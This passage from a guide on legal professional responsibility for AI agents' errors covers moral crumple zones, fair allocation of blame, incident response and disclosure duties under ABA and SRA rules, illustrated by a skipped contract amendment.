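| Moral accountability | Someone who can explain their reasons to the person affected | The partner can't tell the client why the memo left out the amendment |
| Public accountability | An explanation that citizens can get from public bodies | A government department relies on a consultant's report and can't say how the consultant reached its findings |
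| Active responsibility | People who know, and act on, their duty to prevent harm | The technology team thinks only about speed |

A firm can close the gap in moral accountability by keeping good records and the gap in active responsibility by giving people clear duties, whether or not it can close the gap in culpability. The culpability gap still matters because, as Santoni de Sio and Mecacci point out, people who can always escape blame have less reason to be careful. Answering for mistakes therefore can't replace penalties for carelessness.

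### Many hands

Responsibility was hard to assign in large organisations long before AI. Political theorists call this the problem of many hands, because so many people contribute to a result that it is hard to say who was at fault. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci treat AI as a new source of the problem that also makes it worse.

In the supply-contract example, someone in the technology team told the agent to open only files with "contract" in the name. A secretary had saved the amendment as "letter 14 March". The practice manager allowed 15 minutes for reviewing each memo, the partner did not look at the log, and the vendor's software gave no warning that it had skipped a file. Each of these people, and the vendor, could say that the mistake would have been harmless if someone else had done their job.

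Kiener argues that sharing responsibility doesn't divide it, so two people can each be fully responsible for the same thing. He accepts that blame may vary with how much each person contributed, but thinks that everyone who contributed and had a duty to prevent the harm must answer for their part. On this view, the problem is an abundance of responsible people, and the client does not want a separate, partial account from each of them. One person has to collect these accounts and answer for the firm, and the firm should choose that person before anything goes wrong.

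### When the nearest person takes the blame

People often blame whoever was closest to a failure. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) compares that person to the crumple zone of a car, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. A "moral crumple zone" is a person who takes the blame for an automated system they barely controlled, and so protects the system's reputation.

One of her cases is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. Operators shut off emergency pumps because they thought there was too much water in the system, when there was too little. No instrument in the control room showed the level of cooling water directly, and the tank the operators used as a guide stayed full. Managers had also ignored earlier trouble with the filters. Within two weeks, the Los Angeles Times blamed the accident mainly on human error in a front-page headline.

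Elish's other main case is the crash of Air France Flight 447 in 2009, which killed 228 people. Ice blocked the aircraft's speed sensors, the autopilot handed control to the pilots, and they reacted wrongly. The aircraft hit the sea four minutes and 20 seconds after the sensors froze. Two of the three pilots had gained most of their flying experience in highly automated Airbuses, where they spent more time monitoring the aircraft than flying it. The manufacturer knew about the icing problem and had begun replacing the sensors, but not yet on this aircraft. American news reports concentrated on the pilots.

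Under American aviation rules, the pilot in command is directly responsible for the aircraft and has final authority over it. Elish argues that automation has spread control among many people and machines while responsibility has stayed with the pilot. A partner who signs an agent's work could end up in a similar position.

These cases don't show how often this happens. Elish acknowledges that the operators' mistakes made both accidents worse, but she objects to how much of the blame they received. She also describes a case where the blame fell on the manufacturer instead. The Therac-25, a radiotherapy machine, gave patients massive overdoses. By the time the public learned of this, nearly two years after the first overdose, investigators had already traced the fault to the manufacturer. People are more likely to misplace blame when they assign it in the first few days. A firm should therefore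 find out what happened before it tells a client that "a junior made an error".

### When it is fair to blame the junior or the partner

Matthias's first step is still a good test of whether blame is fair. For someone who checks an agent's work, control means having enough time and training, and the power to stop the work.

Suppose a firm tells a trainee to run agents that draft 60 memos a week. Checking a memo properly takes half an hour, so checking them all would take 30 hours. Her other work leaves her ten hours, enough to check 20. One of the other 40 goes to a client with the wrong notice period.

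| What happened | Is it fair to blame the trainee? | Is it fair to blame the partner? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The trainee told the partner she could check only 20, and the partner told her to carry on | No | Yes |
| The trainee recorded all 60 as checked and told nobody | Yes, for the false record | Partly, since she could have worked out that 60 was too many |
| The firm cut the number to 20, and the trainee approved the memo without reading it | Yes | Only if she had reason to doubt the trainee |
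| Managers insisted on 60 despite the partner's objections, and she signed unread memos | No, if she had raised the problem | Yes, though the managers deserve much of the blame |

In the last row, the partner is to blame because she could have refused to sign, and by signing she assured the client that a qualified person stood behind the advice. This may seem harsh, since refusing might have damaged her career, but the client had no way of knowing that nobody had read the memo. It would be unfair to blame her if she had checked the memo properly and the technology team had hidden the filter from her, though she would still have to answer to the client for the advice.

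Blame also depends on training. It would be unfair to blame a trainee who has never written such a memo for not noticing a missing argument. But if the firm told her to compare the list of opened files with the folder and gave her time to do it, inexperience doesn't excuse her for failing to do so.

By this test, the junior in Cork v Smith was not a moral crumple zone, since they could easily have checked the rule and the judge did not let the firm or the supervisors escape blame. The junior might have been one if they had been running dozens of agents against a deadline and the partner had blamed the software's "operator".

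Blame can also shift towards the software, as it did in the experiment by Wiles and colleagues when firms that list agents on their organisation charts called the AI an employee. This suits everyone except the client, who can't get an apology or compensation from software.

Sometimes nobody deserves blame for a mistake, and *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps* argues that such gaps in responsibility are sometimes welcome. One benefit for a firm could be that staff report mistakes sooner if they trust it not to look for someone to blame when nobody is at fault, though the firm still has to deal with the mistakes.

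### What the firm should do, in order

Suppose the law firm has used its agent on 200 supply contracts. The supplier's lawyers write to the manufacturer, claiming that it ended the contract too early because an amendment had extended the notice period to 60 days. The manufacturer forwards the letter to the partner.

The firm should first stop the agent from doing this kind of work and hold any emails or filings waiting to go out. If the same instructions govern how the agent reviews leases, that work should stop too. The clients' deadlines still apply, so people have to take over the urgent tasks.

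Next, the firm should preserve the record before anyone repairs the fault. An engineer who removes the filter that morning may also destroy the best evidence of what went wrong. The firm needs copies of the log, the instructions and settings, the name and version of the model, every draft, and the approvals. It should also ask the vendor to keep its own copies. The SRA's *Code of Conduct for Solicitors, RELs, RFLs and RSLs* requires solicitors to make relevant information available for inspection even when it is held by outside parties whose work is critical to their legal services. An agent's vendor may well be such a party, so the contract should give the firm access to the vendor's records.

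The partner should also call the firm's insurer at this point, though the formal report comes later. The SRA's *Putting matters right when things go wrong, and own interest conflicts* advises solicitors to consult their insurers as early as possible, and especially before admitting liability, because they will probably need the insurer's consent. This needn't delay a warning to the client, because the partner can say that the notice period in the memo was wrong without saying that the firm owes damages.

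Then the firm looks for other affected clients. By comparing the 200 logs with the 200 folders, it finds 40 amendments that the agent never opened. Reading them at 15 minutes each takes ten hours, so two people can do it in a day. Suppose 15 of the amendments change the advice, and four of the affected clients have already acted on the original advice. The partner should ring those four first, then the other 11 before they act. The manufacturer shouldn't have to wait for the search to finish, because it may need to start negotiating with the supplier that afternoon.

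### What the client is entitled to know

American and English rules both require lawyers to own up to mistakes, but they differ in ways that matter for agents. The American Bar Association's Formal Opinion 481, from 2018, bases the duty on the rule that lawyers must keep clients informed, according to the ABA Journal's *Lawyers must inform current clients when they make material errors*. It covers "material" errors. As McGuireWoods' *ABA-481* summarises the test, an error is material if a disinterested lawyer would conclude either of two things:

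- that it is reasonably likely to harm the client
- that it would reasonably cause the client to consider dismissing the lawyer, even if it did no harm

The first part covers the 15 clients who got wrong advice. The other 25 got advice that happened to be right, although the agent had not read the amendments to their contracts. Some of them might reasonably consider leaving if they learned this, so the second part may cover them too.

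A lawyer's duty is less clear when she only suspects a mistake. McGuireWoods describes the duty as applying to a lawyer who believes she "may have" made a material error. But JD Supra's *ABA Explains When a Lawyer Must Tell a Client About a Mistake* points out that the opinion doesn't address whether or when a lawyer who is only concerned about a possible mistake must tell the client. A repeated fault in an agent creates many such suspicions at once. On Monday afternoon the firm knows that 40 amendments went unread but not which of them matter. By reading them promptly, it can avoid having to decide whether to disclose a suspicion.

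English solicitors have a broader duty, with no test of materiality. Under paragraph 7.11 of their code, they must be honest and open with clients when things go wrong. If the client suffers loss or harm, they must put matters right where possible, and explain fully and promptly what happened and the likely impact.

The bigger difference is that Opinion 481 imposes no duty to tell former clients about errors discovered after the work has ended, whereas the SRA applies its duty to former clients too, where the context permits. A hidden fault in an agent may come to light months later, when many of the affected matters have closed. If six of the 15 clients are former clients, an American firm could stay silent under the opinion while those six went on relying on a wrong date. An international firm would do better to follow the SRA's rule everywhere.

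A full explanation should include the agent's part in the mistake. The partner might say that an agent prepared the memo, that its settings made it skip the amendment, and that she did not compare its log with the folder. If she says only that there was "an oversight", the client can't judge whether to trust the firm's other advice. A firm that explains its mistake before finding out what happened can also end up giving a false account, as Pinsent Masons did in its second letter.

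### Putting it right and reporting it

The firm now has to correct the advice and pay any compensation it owes. But it may not be the right firm to advise the client on what to do next. Suppose the supplier offers to settle for £60,000. The client has to decide whether to accept, fight on, or sue its lawyers, and the partner's own interests depend on that decision. In the SRA's view, she can't act for the client here and should tell it to get independent advice. The firm may offer to pay for that advice, after checking with its insurer if it wants to recover the cost.

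The SRA's guidance gives solicitors some scope to repair mistakes under this rule. RPC's *What's gone wrong with putting things right?* reports that, after a disciplinary case against the firm Howell-Jones, some lawyers worry the rule makes this almost impossible. Under the guidance, a solicitor may be able to correct a simple drafting error if the client agrees and the other side is happy to change it. She can also take urgent steps to protect a client who has no time to find another firm, as long as she first informs her insurer if she needs to, gets the client's informed consent and then refers the client for independent advice. For the 11 clients who haven't acted yet, a corrected memo at no charge may be enough.

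The firm should then tell its insurer about all 15 affected clients, because any of them might claim later. The SRA requires solicitors to report facts that they reasonably believe could amount to a serious breach of its rules, including their own breaches. They can meet this duty by telling the firm's compliance officer, on the understanding that the officer will pass the report on. One missed amendment may not be serious enough to report, but 15 wrong memos, after a trainee had warned that nobody had time to check them, probably are. The guidance also recommends keeping a detailed record of these decisions, including the reasons for not reporting something.

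The firm should restart the agent only after that, and it should change more than the faulty filter. It could automate the comparison of the log and the folder, test the new settings on the 40 contracts that failed, and have someone check every memo for the first few weeks. If the real cause was a target of 60 memos a week, the firm has to reduce the target or hire reviewers. Disciplining the trainee while keeping the target would make her a moral crumple zone and leave the next client with the same risk.

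### What a named owner and a log need

McKinsey recommends that at least one human role in every area of a business oversee how that area's agents are deployed. It also warns that without explicit accountability, nobody will know who should build the lessons of a failure into the workflow. This is sensible, but naming an owner does little by itself. The steps above suggest what the owner must be able to do and what the log must contain.

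| Step | What the owner needs | What the log must contain |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Stop the agent | Power to suspend it without asking anyone, and a deputy for holidays | Tasks in progress and messages waiting to go out |
| Preserve the record | A contractual right to the vendor's records | Instructions, settings and model version for each task, and who changed them |
| Find other clients | A list of every matter the agent has worked on | Files and sources opened, and searches that failed |
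| Tell the client | Access to the partner responsible for each client | The exact version sent, with the time and recipient |
| Correct and compensate | A budget for urgent remedial work | Every action taken in the client's affairs |
| Report | Direct contact with the insurer and compliance officer | Who reviewed the work, for how long, what they opened and what doubts they raised |
| Change the process | Authority over targets and staffing | Test results before and after each change |

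An owner who lacks these powers is, much like Elish's pilots, responsible for something that other people control. If managers won't give the owner authority over the targets they set, one of those managers should be the owner.

The reviewers' part of the log protects them as well as the client. If it shows that a trainee had ten hours for 60 memos and reported the problem twice, the firm can't easily blame her. The firm could also use the log to watch reviewers minute by minute, which would encourage them to leave a document open without reading it. The firm should tell reviewers what it records and why.

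The firm also has to keep the log for years, because a client may sue long after the work is done. If a vendor deletes its records after 90 days, the firm needs its own copy from the start. That copy will contain clients' confidential information and needs the same protection as their files.
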